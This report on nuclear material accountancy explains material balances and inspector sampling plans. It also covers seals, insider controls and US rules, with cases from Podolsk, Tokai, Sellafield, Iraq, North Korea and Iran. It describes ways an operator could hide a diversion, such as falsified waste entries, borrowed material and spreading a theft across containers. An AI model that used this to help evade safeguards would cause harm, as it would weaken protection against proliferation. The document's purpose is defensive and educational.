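In "diversion into MUF", the operator takes 8 kg of plutonium and reports the remaining stock honestly. The missing 8 kg appears in MUF, and the operator hopes that inspectors will blame measurement error. This works best at a plant with a large σMUF, so a state that plans to divert material has a reason to keep its measurements imprecise.

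In "diversion into D", the operator takes the plutonium but leaves the old figure in the stock list, so MUF does not change. D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's. Inspectors can find the loss only by measuring the cans.

False entries for waste have the same effect. If the plant discarded 4 kg but records 12 kg, the extra 8 kg closes the balance. The IAEA calls entries such as discards, transfers to waste and nuclear losses "MUF tuners", because an operator can adjust them to produce any MUF if they go unverified. Material can also disappear between two sites, with each attributing the loss to errors in the other's measurements, so the IAEA also tests shipper/receiver differences and tracks their running total.

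### How many cans to check

Inspectors seldom have time to measure a whole store, so they measure a random sample and infer the rest. *Statistics applied to safeguards*, an elementary text, covers both this sampling problem and the evaluation of MUF.

Let the store hold N cans, of which the operator has falsified d. If an inspector picks n cans at random, the chance of missing any particular false can is 1 − n/N. The chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting this equal to β, the probability of failure that the inspector will accept, gives the IAEA's formula:

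n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

In a store of 200 cans that hold 2 kg each, the operator has to empty at least four to obtain 8 kg. For a detection probability of 90%, β is 0.1, and n is 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 87.5. The inspector rounds this up and samples 88 cans. The exact chance that the sample includes at least one of the four emptied cans is 90.4%.

The IAEA commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%. In this store, inspectors would have to check 11, 32 or 88 cans to reach them, so a 90% chance of detection requires almost three times as many cans as a 50% chance.

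The size of the containers matters too. Each store in this table holds 400 kg of plutonium:

| Store | Cans the operator must empty to obtain 8 kg | Cans to check for 90% detection | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cans of 8 kg | 1 | 45 | 90% |
| 200 cans of 2 kg | 4 | 88 | 44% |
| 2,000 cans of 0.2 kg | 40 | 112 | 6% |

If a single can holds a significant quantity, the inspector has to check nearly every can. If the cans are small, the operator has to falsify many of them to hide the loss of that much material, and a modest sample will probably include one of the falsified cans.

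This assumes that the inspector always recognises a false can when he measures it. If he recognised one only 80% of the time, the same 88 cans would give a detection probability of about 82%. The operator must also be unable to predict the sample, so he has to hand over his list before he learns which cans the inspector has chosen.

A careful operator would not leave empty cans to find. He could take a little from many cans instead, and the IAEA plans for three degrees of falsification:

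| How the operator takes 8 kg from the 200 cans | IAEA term | Cans to check | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 kg from 4 cans | Gross defect | 88 | A quick test for plutonium |
| 200 g from each of 40 cans | Partial defect | 12 | Neutron counting, accurate to about 1% |
| 40 g from every can | Bias defect | 3 | Laboratory analysis, accurate to about 0.2% |

In the last case every can is short, so checking one would be enough, and the formula gives a larger sample than necessary. Spreading the theft over more cans makes inspectors more likely to pick a false one but less likely to recognise it, because less is missing from each one. Inspectors therefore give many of the sampled cans a quick test and send material from a few to the laboratory.

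### The D statistic and the inspector's own balance

Comparing one can at a time wastes some information. If the inspector finds slightly less than the operator declared in can after can, the pattern may be significant even though no single result is. The D statistic adds up the differences and projects them onto the whole group of cans:

D = (N/n) × sum of (operator's value − inspector's value)

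Suppose the operator has taken 40 g from every can and the inspector measures ten of them by neutron counting. With the IAEA's target accuracies, the comparison for one can has a standard deviation of about 23 g, so chance could easily explain a gap of 40 g. But if the ten cans are short by 40 g on average, D is 200 × 0.04 kg = 8 kg. Its standard deviation is about 2.5 kg, mostly from systematic error, so D is more than three standard deviations from zero.

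Krieger, Bevill and colleagues explain in *The effectiveness of sampling plans* (2023) that the IAEA's current plans assume can-by-can tests, in which any difference above a threshold raises an alarm. They analysed plans that also use the D statistic.

D is a poor estimate of the loss when the operator has emptied a few cans completely. In the sample of 88, each empty can adds 2 × 200/88, or 4.5 kg, to D. Exactly 8 kg is missing, but D comes out near 0, 4.5, 9, 14 or 18 kg, depending on how many of the four empty cans the inspector picks. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how falsification widens the spread of D and can make its distribution differ markedly from a bell curve. In such a case, finding one empty can is better evidence than the projected total.

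To check the balance itself, inspectors work out the differences for each term of the MUF equation and combine them with the same signs as in that equation. An overstated closing stock therefore makes D negative. Subtracting D from MUF gives the MUF that the inspectors' own measurements imply. This table leaves out measurement error:

| What the operator does | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
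| Takes nothing | 0 kg | 0 kg | 0 kg |
| Takes 8 kg and reports the lower stock | 8 kg | 0 kg | 8 kg |
| Takes 8 kg and keeps the old stock figures | 0 kg | −8 kg | 8 kg |
| Takes 8 kg and hides half with false figures | 4 kg | −4 kg | 8 kg |

If inspectors looked only at MUF, the operator could hide half of the 8 kg loss and leave 4 kg in the balance, just under the fuel plant's alarm threshold of 4.2 kg. But MUF − D is 8 kg however much of the loss he hides.

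MUF − D is less certain than MUF because inspectors measure fewer items than the operator does, often with quicker and less accurate instruments. If the standard deviation of MUF − D were 4 kg, compared with 2.5 kg for MUF, the chance of detecting the loss would fall from 93% to 64%. Where inspectors have measured nothing in a group of items, they use the operator's figure for it, so a false entry there also makes their own estimate wrong.

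### Borrowed material

A state can also hide a removal by borrowing real plutonium from another plant. Suppose two plants each declare 100 cans and the state has removed four from the first. It moves four cans from the second plant to the first before the first is inspected on Monday, then returns them before the second is inspected on Friday. The inspectors count 100 cans at each plant. Measuring the cans more accurately would not reveal the removal, because every can is genuine.

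If two teams visit on the same day, they find 196 cans instead of 200, because a can cannot be in two places at once. The IAEA calls these visits simultaneous inspections. They may take place at plants of the same type, such as two similar reactors, or at plants that handle the same material one after another. A short gap between the visits is acceptable if it leaves no time to move anything.

Simultaneous visits need several teams at once, but at fuel fabrication plants, inspections at short notice can replace them. Under the standard agreement, a state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. A week is long enough to borrow a few cans of material from another plant. But the agreement also allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections without notice. At fabrication plants, the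 IAEA inspects on random dates at short notice, and the operator regularly files data on the plant's operations in a "mailbox". By the time an inspector arrives, the operator has already declared figures that the plant has to match.

These methods verify declared stock, and finding material that a state never declared is a separate problem.

### Seals and cameras

Inspectors can also seal the cans they have counted at the first plant, so that nobody can present the contents for counting again at the second without leaving evidence. Seals and cameras are meant to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that measured material has not been changed or moved.

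A seal joins the moving parts of a container, such as its lid and body, so that nobody can reach the contents without breaking the seal or the container. Inspectors examine the seal, its attachment and the container, since an intact seal is weak evidence if the container has a hole in it. The IAEA's passive seals carry unique markings that inspectors check later. Its active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of, for example, fibre-optic cable and records each opening.

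Seals reduce the number of cans inspectors have to measure. Suppose inspectors measured 160 of the 200 cans last year and sealed them. If the seals are sound, the operator could have taken plutonium only from the other 40. Under the formula, inspectors then have to measure 18 cans instead of 88, although they also have to check the seals.

Cameras record what happens while inspectors are away. They can show that nobody opened a storage pond or moved a transport flask, and during a stocktaking they help inspectors check that nobody presents the same item twice. Inspectors can also "freeze" newly arrived material under seal until someone has time to measure it.

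Because the inspected party owns the plant where this equipment is installed, the IAEA has the equipment's security reviewed before use, sometimes by outside experts. It also authenticates the data, because a state could otherwise feed old pictures of an undisturbed store to a camera's recorder.

A seal can only preserve a measurement that has already been made. If someone recorded 2 kg for a can that held 1.9 kg and then sealed it, the seal will preserve the wrong figure for years. A broken seal doesn't prove theft either, because a worker may have knocked it off. The IAEA settles such cases by measuring the material again. Where remeasuring would be difficult, it normally relies on two containment or surveillance measures, so that the record survives if one fails.

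### Control and accountancy

Access control may fail against an insider who wants to steal, because the plant has authorised him to enter. In its guidance on insiders, the IAEA includes managers, contractors and temporary staff among the possible thieves, and warns that the people who run the accounts or the guard force might be among them.

Plants therefore combine accountancy with material control. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2019) describes control as the administrative and technical measures that keep anyone from misusing material or removing it without approval and proper accounting. Accountancy establishes how much material there is. The practical difference between them is largely one of timing:

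| Measure | When it can stop or reveal a theft |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and locked storage | Before the thief reaches the material |
| Two-person rule, live video | While he is handling it |
| Radiation and metal detectors at exits | As he carries it out |
| Spot checks of items and seals | At the next check |
| Physical inventory and MUF | At the next stocktaking, perhaps months later |

In the guidance's example of failed controls, a thief defeats a seal, takes some of the contents and alters the accounting record to match what is left. If nobody notices either action, the theft is discovered only when someone remeasures the material or the next stocktaking produces a MUF.

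By then the thief may have sold the material. Accountancy can still establish how much is missing and of what kind, which the police will need to know. It can also deter a thief who expects the plant to notice the loss. Unlike accountancy, controls do not depend on a measurable deficit, so AI companies can use some of them too.

### The two-person rule and separation of duties

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with sensitive material. The IAEA recommends it for stores that hold the most sensitive category of plutonium or high enriched uranium, whenever someone opens the room, works inside it or takes an item out. Both people need an unobstructed view of each other and of the material, and enough training to recognise a wrong procedure. Technical measures can enforce the rule. For example, a door can have two locks, with no employee holding both keys.

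Separation of duties applies the same idea to paperwork. One employee calibrates the scale and weighs a container, and another independently records the result. Staff who pack a shipment should not be able to record it without someone else's approval. The accounting manager should be independent of the departments that process material, since a production manager has reasons to want a discrepancy explained quickly. Accounting staff should need permission to access the security systems, as should security staff to access the accounts.

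An insider who cannot falsify a record alone may try to take amounts too small for the plant to measure. The guidance tells plants to treat the alarm threshold of their exit detectors as sensitive information, because an employee who knew it could work out how much to carry without setting off the alarm. It also advises them to monitor waste and drains, and to watch small laboratory samples, which someone could accumulate. Storing natural and high enriched uranium separately makes it harder to substitute one for the other.

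Between stocktakings, staff check a random sample of items. They confirm that each is in the right place, with the right label and an intact seal, and they can do this while the plant is running. If they keep finding mistakes, the plant should check more often and look for the cause.

These controls are weaker against employees who work together. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, examined ten Russian and other post-Soviet trafficking cases from 1992–1995, and in most of them the thief was an employee acting alone. But they also describe an attempt, reported in 1998, by a group of employees in Russia's Chelyabinsk region to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. The security service said it had stopped them, and they apparently removed nothing. Two accomplices can satisfy a two-person rule, so a plant also needs checks by people outside the work group.

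### American limits on the balance

American rules set numerical limits on how uncertain a balance may be and how large a discrepancy can be before the plant must investigate. They use the terms "inventory difference" for MUF and "standard error" for σMUF.

Plants with the most sensitive material must take an inventory at least every six months, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. They must investigate and report any standard error of 0.1% or more of the "active inventory", and any difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed amount (200 grams for plutonium). For moderately sensitive material, the eCFR allows nine months between inventories and a standard error of up to 0.125%.

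The active inventory is the sum of the opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock, excluding any value that appears more than once from the same measurement. An untouched sealed can appears in both the opening and closing stock with the same value, so it is excluded. A plant therefore cannot make its error look small by keeping a large idle stock.

The imaginary fuel plant would fail this test. Over six months its active inventory would be about 1,000 kg, which makes the limit 1 kg, but the standard error would be about 1.8 kg. Two-thirds of the variance would come from the stocktakings, which are accurate only to 1%. To comply, the plant would have to clean out its equipment more thoroughly or measure the contents more accurately. Even if it reduced the standard error to 1 kg, the rule would require an investigation only when a difference exceeded 3 kg, so a theft of 2 kg would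 probably go unnoticed.

For this reason the rules for the most sensitive material add tests on individual process steps. The eCFR requires plants to investigate a process difference greater than both three standard deviations and 25 grams, and to analyse the sequence of results for a pattern of losses or gains. A test on a single step, like one on a small material balance area, can be more sensitive than a test on the whole plant. The trend analysis is meant to catch a thief who keeps each removal small, though he still has the advantages of protracted diversion.

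The rules for moderately sensitive material also require a unique identity for every item and an independent assessment of the whole system at least every 18 months, according to the eCFR. The rules for low enriched uranium, as reproduced by FindLaw, are much looser. Twice the standard error must stay below the greater of 9 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25% of the active inventory. Plants must still separate key responsibilities.

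These rules apply to the companies the NRC licenses. The Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons sites, has its own orders on control and accountability.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing prescriptive requirements for security and fitness for duty with performance-based ones. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) describes the proposal as part of an overhaul that President Trump ordered to speed up the deployment of new nuclear technology. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the date for the final rule. Performance-based rules specify the result and leave more of the method to the operator, so their value against insiders will depend on how realistically plants test themselves.

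### The theft at Podolsk

In 1992 an engineer named Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from the Luch Scientific Production Association at Podolsk, south of Moscow. Potter and Sokova list the theft as the first case of trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for proliferation. The stolen uranium contained about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, about 6% of the IAEA's significant quantity for high enriched uranium but 56 times the 25-gram figure in the American process test.

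Smirnov described the theft in a 1996 interview with the American television programme Frontline, published as *Yuri Smirnov*. Inflation had made his salary almost worthless, and he hoped to earn about $500 to pay for a refrigerator, a stove and repairs to his flat. He took the uranium in small amounts over several months, when his colleagues were out of the room. The exits had no radiation detectors.

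The theft did not show up in the accounts because the plant expected to lose some uranium. Some always stuck to equipment or went into waste, and according to Smirnov the rules allowed for "irretrievable losses" of around 3%. By working neatly he lost less than that and kept about 1% for himself. If his percentages are right, the permitted loss over the period was about 4.6 kg, or three times what he stole.

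An allowance of this kind has the same defect as waste calculated by difference. The plant assumed that the missing uranium was in the waste, but nobody measured the waste. A 1994 review of Russian plants, quoted by PBS, criticised the practice more widely. At Mayak, a much larger plant, the normal loss was between 0.08% and 0.85%, or up to 8.5 kg per tonne. The review also found that one store at Luch kept finished material in unmarked containers.

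Smirnov's job made the theft easier. He weighed the uranium, accounted for it and dispensed it to research teams, according to *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Separation of duties would have assigned the weighing and the record-keeping to different people, and a two-person rule would have kept him from being alone with the material. A detector at the gate might have caught him carrying the uranium out, though he could have tried to shield it. An American-style process test would have flagged a removal of 60 grams, a typical amount by his account, only if the step's normal variation had a standard deviation below 20 grams.

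Smirnov recalled taking one or two small containers at a time over three and a half months. Zaitseva and Steinhausler describe almost daily removals of gram amounts over four months, and Potter and Sokova give a period of five months. The sources agree that the plant did not discover the theft. Police found the uranium in October 1992 when they arrested Smirnov at Podolsk station with some neighbours, whom they suspected of stealing batteries from another factory.

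Smirnov said that the authorities did not know what to do with the recovered uranium because "it's not possible to add it to the totals". The plant had presumably already written it off as a normal loss, so its books showed nothing missing.

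## What accountancy has caught and what it has missed

At Podolsk, a thief took uranium and the books showed no shortage. By contrast, in most of the large discrepancies that plants and governments have made public, the books showed a shortage of tens or hundreds of kilograms of plutonium, and investigators found much of it in waste tanks, inside equipment or in a pool of acid on a cell floor. Accountancy had detected a real difference between the records and the material, but finding the explanation sometimes took decades.

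### Tokai's 206 kg

In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed a 206 kg gap between reactor operators' calculations of plutonium and the Tokai reprocessing plant's measurements. The gap was about 3% of the plutonium the plant had extracted from 1,003 tonnes of spent fuel, or roughly one significant quantity for every year of operation.

A working group from the Japanese government, the IAEA and the operator explained all but 59 kg of the accounting discrepancy at the Tokai reprocessing plant, according to a 2003 report by Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*.

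The most important finding was that some plutonium had never passed through the tank where the plant measured its receipts. The plant dissolved the fuel and then filtered the solution. When staff washed the filters, the washings carried undissolved residue by a separate route to the tanks for highly radioactive waste. Better analysis of those tanks showed that they held 94 kg of plutonium, and another 17 kg had already gone to a plant that turns liquid waste into glass. About 4 kg of this total had passed through the measuring tank, so the amount that bypassed it was 106 kg after rounding.

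The operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory developed a neutron detector to measure the plutonium stuck to the chopped fuel tubes. Its measurements raised the earlier estimate by 12 kg.

A plant's ledger uses the receiver's measurement, so plutonium that bypassed the tank was missing from Tokai's books from the start. Because the waste stream had no key measurement point, removing the plutonium from it would probably not have changed the plant's MUF. The only sign of the missing plutonium was the shipper/receiver difference, which depended on an uncertain reactor calculation. A thief would have had little use for plutonium in intensely radioactive liquid.

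The science ministry (MEXT) attributed the discrepancy to a computational error, according to The Japan Times. That may describe the 59 kg that remained unexplained, but not the 106 kg, which was real plutonium in the wrong place. MEXT judged the 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, to be reasonable given measurement and calculation errors. It probably is, but a gap that measurement error can explain could also hide a diversion. The conclusion that nobody had diverted plutonium therefore relied on seals, cameras and inspections as well as the accounts.

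The IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. MEXT admitted that the correction had taken too long and promised to apply the experience at Rokkasho.

### Dust in the glove boxes

A second plant at Tokai made plutonium fuel. Its workers handled the powder in glove boxes, sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. In May 1994 officials confirmed that 70 kg of plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 of these boxes, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor.

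The plant's designers had expected about 1.5 kg of plutonium to stick in each box, or 25 kg in all. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* gives the officials' revised figures of about 43 kg in three of the boxes and 29 kg in the other fourteen. Each of the three worst boxes held, on average, nearly ten times the expected amount, while the rest averaged about 2 kg. If the plant had used the design estimate at a stocktaking, its balance would have been about 45 kg short. Yukiya Amano, a Japanese official who later led the IAEA, acknowledged that the work had left more plutonium behind than expected.

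The Nuclear Control Institute, which had published Miller's criticism of safeguards four years earlier, asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* described the 70 kg as unaccounted for and enough for nine bombs. Japanese officials said they knew where the plutonium was.

Both positions were defensible. Dust in a known glove box is not missing, but the operator has to estimate its amount from radiation readings taken through the equipment. If those readings had a standard error of 10%, the figure of 70 kg would be uncertain by 7 kg. Under the 3.3σ rule, inspectors could reliably detect a removal only if it was at least about 23 kg, or nearly three significant quantities. The operator can reduce this uncertainty by taking the dust out and weighing it.

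### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, processed spent fuel from British and foreign reactors. In 2004 a pipe feeding dissolved fuel into one of its two measuring tanks began to crack. The tank hung from the ceiling so that operators could weigh it, and years of vibration had weakened the pipe. The dissolved fuel leaked onto the floor of a sealed, heavily shielded cell that nobody could enter.

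The plant worked in campaigns, each a run of fuel that it accounted for separately. Nuclear Engineering International reconstructed the events from the operator's own inquiry:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2004 | The leak probably begins |
| August 2004 | One campaign shows a shipper/receiver difference of 0.59%, just outside the normal range of ±0.45% |
| 28 August 2004 | A sample from the cell's drainage pit contains 50 grams of uranium per litre, but the result does not reach decision-makers |
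| 15 January 2005 | The leak suddenly gets worse |
| 17 March 2005 | The next campaign shows a difference of 3%, and staff suspect a calculation error |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final results show differences of 3.9% and 9% |
| 15 April 2005 | Managers request a camera inspection |
| 18 April 2005 | A mass balance shows about 19 tonnes of uranium missing |
| 20 April 2005 | The camera inspection reveals the pool |

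The pool held 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium, according to *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, Livens and Bodel's case study for the Royal Academy of Engineering. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* attributes these figures to the British safety regulator. The plutonium amounted to twenty significant quantities. The first estimate of 19 tonnes of uranium was close. The two uranium figures imply concentrations between 220 and 270 grams per litre, and the plant's solution normally contained about 250.

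Accountancy led to the discovery of the leak, but Livens and Bodel point out that the plant kept accounts to meet non-proliferation commitments and relied on other instruments to detect leaks within days. Those instruments had failed. The level gauge in the drainage pit was stuck, and it had been in a "low" alarm state 85% of the time since 2000, so operators had learned to ignore it. The material balance worked because it did not depend on the gauge. Solution that leaked before reaching the tank was missing from the plant's measured receipts.

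However, Livens and Bodel note that calculating the balance could take more than a month after a campaign ended. Another five weeks then passed between the 3% result and the discovery of the leak. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that staff considered such a large loss impossible in a new, fully welded plant and assumed that the paperwork was wrong. Yet 3% was more than six times the normal limit, far too large for ordinary measurement error. The second campaign's result could have prompted an inspection in March.

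The leak was also an unusually easy loss to detect, because it was large and nobody was trying to hide it. If someone had taken 8 kg, one-twentieth of the amount in the pool, over the same campaigns, the differences would have been proportionally smaller, at 0.45% or less, and would have looked normal.

No plutonium left the cell, and workers pumped the solution back into the plant in May 2005. The following year the European Commission, which runs its own nuclear safeguards, formally warned the operator about its accounting and reporting. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) covered procedures across Sellafield and did not find that anyone had lost or diverted material.

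### America's 2.4 tonnes

The gap in the American government's plutonium accounts is much larger than any of these. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) covers the weapons programme from its start, and updates an account that the department published in 1996. All figures are in tonnes:

| | To September 1994 | To September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
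| Used in war and in nuclear tests | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Decayed, or consumed in reactors | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Transferred to industry or abroad | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Stock that should remain | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Recorded stock | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Cumulative inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The remaining difference equals 300 significant quantities. The difference had fallen by 0.4 tonnes because workers recovered plutonium while emptying and closing buildings, about 0.3 tonnes at the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford in Washington state. Fifty significant quantities recorded as missing were therefore still on the sites.

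The department attributes much of the rest to waste that contained more plutonium than the records showed. Rocky Flats accounts for 0.9 tonnes of the remaining difference, and the department links 0.8 tonnes of that to waste the plant sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. Hanford accounts for another 1.1 tonnes. Some of the missing plutonium may never have existed, because the department is also unsure how much its reactors produced in the early decades.

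Random yearly errors would have partly cancelled out over 65 years. A persistent shortfall suggests repeated errors in the same direction, and underestimated waste is a likely one. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Energy's 1996 account, dates 68% of the difference to before the late 1960s, when measurements and reactor calculations were less accurate.

The department also argues that the differences suggest measurement problems rather than theft, because they were largest at the sites with the largest throughput. This argument is weaker, as a large and poorly measured flow is also where a thief could most easily hide a removal. The plutonium recovered at Rocky Flats and Hanford is better evidence for the department's view. The department says it investigates every difference for theft and checks it against security records, since it does not consider it prudent to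 rule theft out. The accounts alone cannot settle the question, because a theft of eight kilograms would be only 0.3% of the remaining gap.

### Iraq and the undeclared programme

In each of these cases the accounts covered the plant concerned and most of its material. But a state can also leave a stock or an entire plant out of its accounts. Suppose it omits a hidden stock of H kilograms from every inventory. The opening and closing figures are then both too low by H:

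MUF = (PB − H) + X − Y − (PE − H) = PB + X − Y − PE

H cancels, so the balance is the same as if the hidden stock did not exist. Constant hold-up is invisible for the same reason, but here the state creates the cancellation on purpose.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. In other buildings at the centre, Iraqi scientists were secretly developing a way to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, and Iraq was building a production plant for it at Tarmiya. Iraq had declared neither the enrichment work nor the uranium used in it, so no material balance could show a deficit. It had also secretly irradiated uranium in an inspected reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the war, when the United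 Nations Security Council gave them much wider powers.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract high enriched uranium from its declared fuel for a bomb. The Gulf War stopped the work, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. They had been visiting about every six months, so accountancy would probably have revealed the removal, but perhaps not before Iraq had made the uranium into a weapon core.

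### North Korea's opening declaration

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the following month the government declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium at its Yongbyon site, in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors had no earlier balance to compare with this figure, because the declaration was the opening inventory. If North Korea had understated it, every later MUF could still have been zero.

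The contradiction came from the composition of the plutonium. Reprocessing removes nearly all the americium-241 that decaying plutonium-241 has produced. The americium then starts to build up again, so the amount present shows how long ago someone separated the plutonium. If the americium was zero at separation, and its own much slower decay is ignored, the ratio after t years is

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.35) − 1

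For samples taken in 1992, the formula gives:

| Year of separation | Approximate age | Americium-241 per 100 atoms of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1 year | 4.9 |
| 1990 | 2 years | 10.1 |
| 1989 | 3 years | 15.6 |

If North Korea had run only one reprocessing campaign, its plutonium samples should all have been the same age. Inspectors wiped surfaces at Yongbyon, and the IAEA's analysis of the traces pointed to at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match those in its waste, although both should have come from the same fuel.

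This method has the opposite weakness to a material balance. The samples were good evidence that the declaration was false, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The waste from all the campaigns would have helped determine the amount. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

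### From correct to complete declarations

Inspectors now ask whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is present in the declared amounts, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. Material accountancy addresses correctness. Iraq's declaration of its reactor fuel was correct but very incomplete, and the North Korean samples raised doubts about whether that country's declaration was complete.

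The standard agreement also covers material that a state has not declared, so the IAEA already had a legal basis for checking that declarations were complete. But in practice, routine inspectors had gone to declared places and checked declared material. In 1992 the IAEA's Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections elsewhere. It also asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrived.

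The largest change was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that accept it must also report on activities such as uranium mining, centrifuge manufacture and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors get access to more places, often at a day's notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. Particles of high enriched uranium in a plant that has declared only low enriched uranium need an explanation, even if every kilogram in the books is present.

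None of these methods has an equivalent of σMUF. An inspector can calculate the probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg from a declared store, but has no comparable way to calculate the probability of finding a plant that nobody suspects. The IAEA's conclusion that a state has no undeclared material is therefore a judgement based on many kinds of information.

According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the crises in Iraq, North Korea and Iran drew international attention to undeclared plants, although verifying declared material remained the foundation of safeguards. That verification can also help expose undeclared plants. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, and if inspectors can account for all the declared uranium, the state must also hide another source, such as a mine or an import, and the plants that process it, which gives inspectors more activities they might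 find.

### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% before Israel attacked the country on 13 June 2025. At 60%, this stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Unlike the secret Iraqi programme, this stock was in the accounts, and inspectors had been checking it.

The United States joined the attack, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites since. In July 2025 the agency reminded Iran that its timeliness goal for high enriched uranium was one month, so verification was already overdue, according to a report by the IAEA (2025) to its Board that November. By November the agency had gone five months without access. It had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the declared stocks at the affected sites,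 according to PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

The agency also asked Iran for a special report on its high and low enriched uranium and for updated designs of the damaged plants (IAEA, 2026). States must submit such a report when they may have lost material, and in November 2025 the agency reminded Iran that its report was due "without delay", according to a later IAEA report (2026).

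By February 2026, inspectors had returned at least once to each facility unaffected by the strikes, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. But they could not provide any information on the enriched stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", Newsday reported from the same IAEA document. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* added that the agency and Western powers believed that most of the uranium was intact, but nobody had measured it.

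On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The new war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In March the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Shafaq News reported that the agency's overall assessment had barely changed after three months of war.

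The latest IAEA report, which member states received on 13 November 2026, showed little change 17 months after the first strikes. Iran had told the agency it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Iran also said it remained committed to its safeguards obligations and would resume meeting them when conditions allowed. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has told the IAEA's Board that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

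Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor on 12–15 September. The Associated Press calls it the only facility inspected since June 2025, which conflicts with the February report that inspectors had visited every unaffected facility at least once. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so the visit gave no information about the 440.9 kg.

Completeness is also in doubt. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels.

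### Recovering lost knowledge

When the record kept by seals and cameras is interrupted, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement, but the uranium still exists and they can measure it again. If Iran gave them access to the cylinders, inspectors could weigh them, use gamma rays to check the enrichment and send samples to a laboratory. They would not need to know who had moved the cylinders.

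The result would be a new physical inventory to compare with the old one. Suppose the stock was exactly 440.9 kg at 60%, and that Iran has added nothing to it:

| What inspectors find | Uranium-235 found | Uranium-235 missing |
|---|---|---|
| 440.9 kg at 60% | 264.5 kg | None |
| 400 kg at 60% | 240.0 kg | 24.5 kg, about one significant quantity |
| 189 kg at 20% | 37.8 kg | 226.7 kg, about nine significant quantities |

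The last row shows what would remain if Iran had secretly enriched the whole stock to 90%, removed the 252 kg of product and left the depleted part behind. Any uranium-235 that Iran removed would be missing from the cylinders, so finding every cylinder with its declared contents would be strong evidence that Iran had not diverted the stock.

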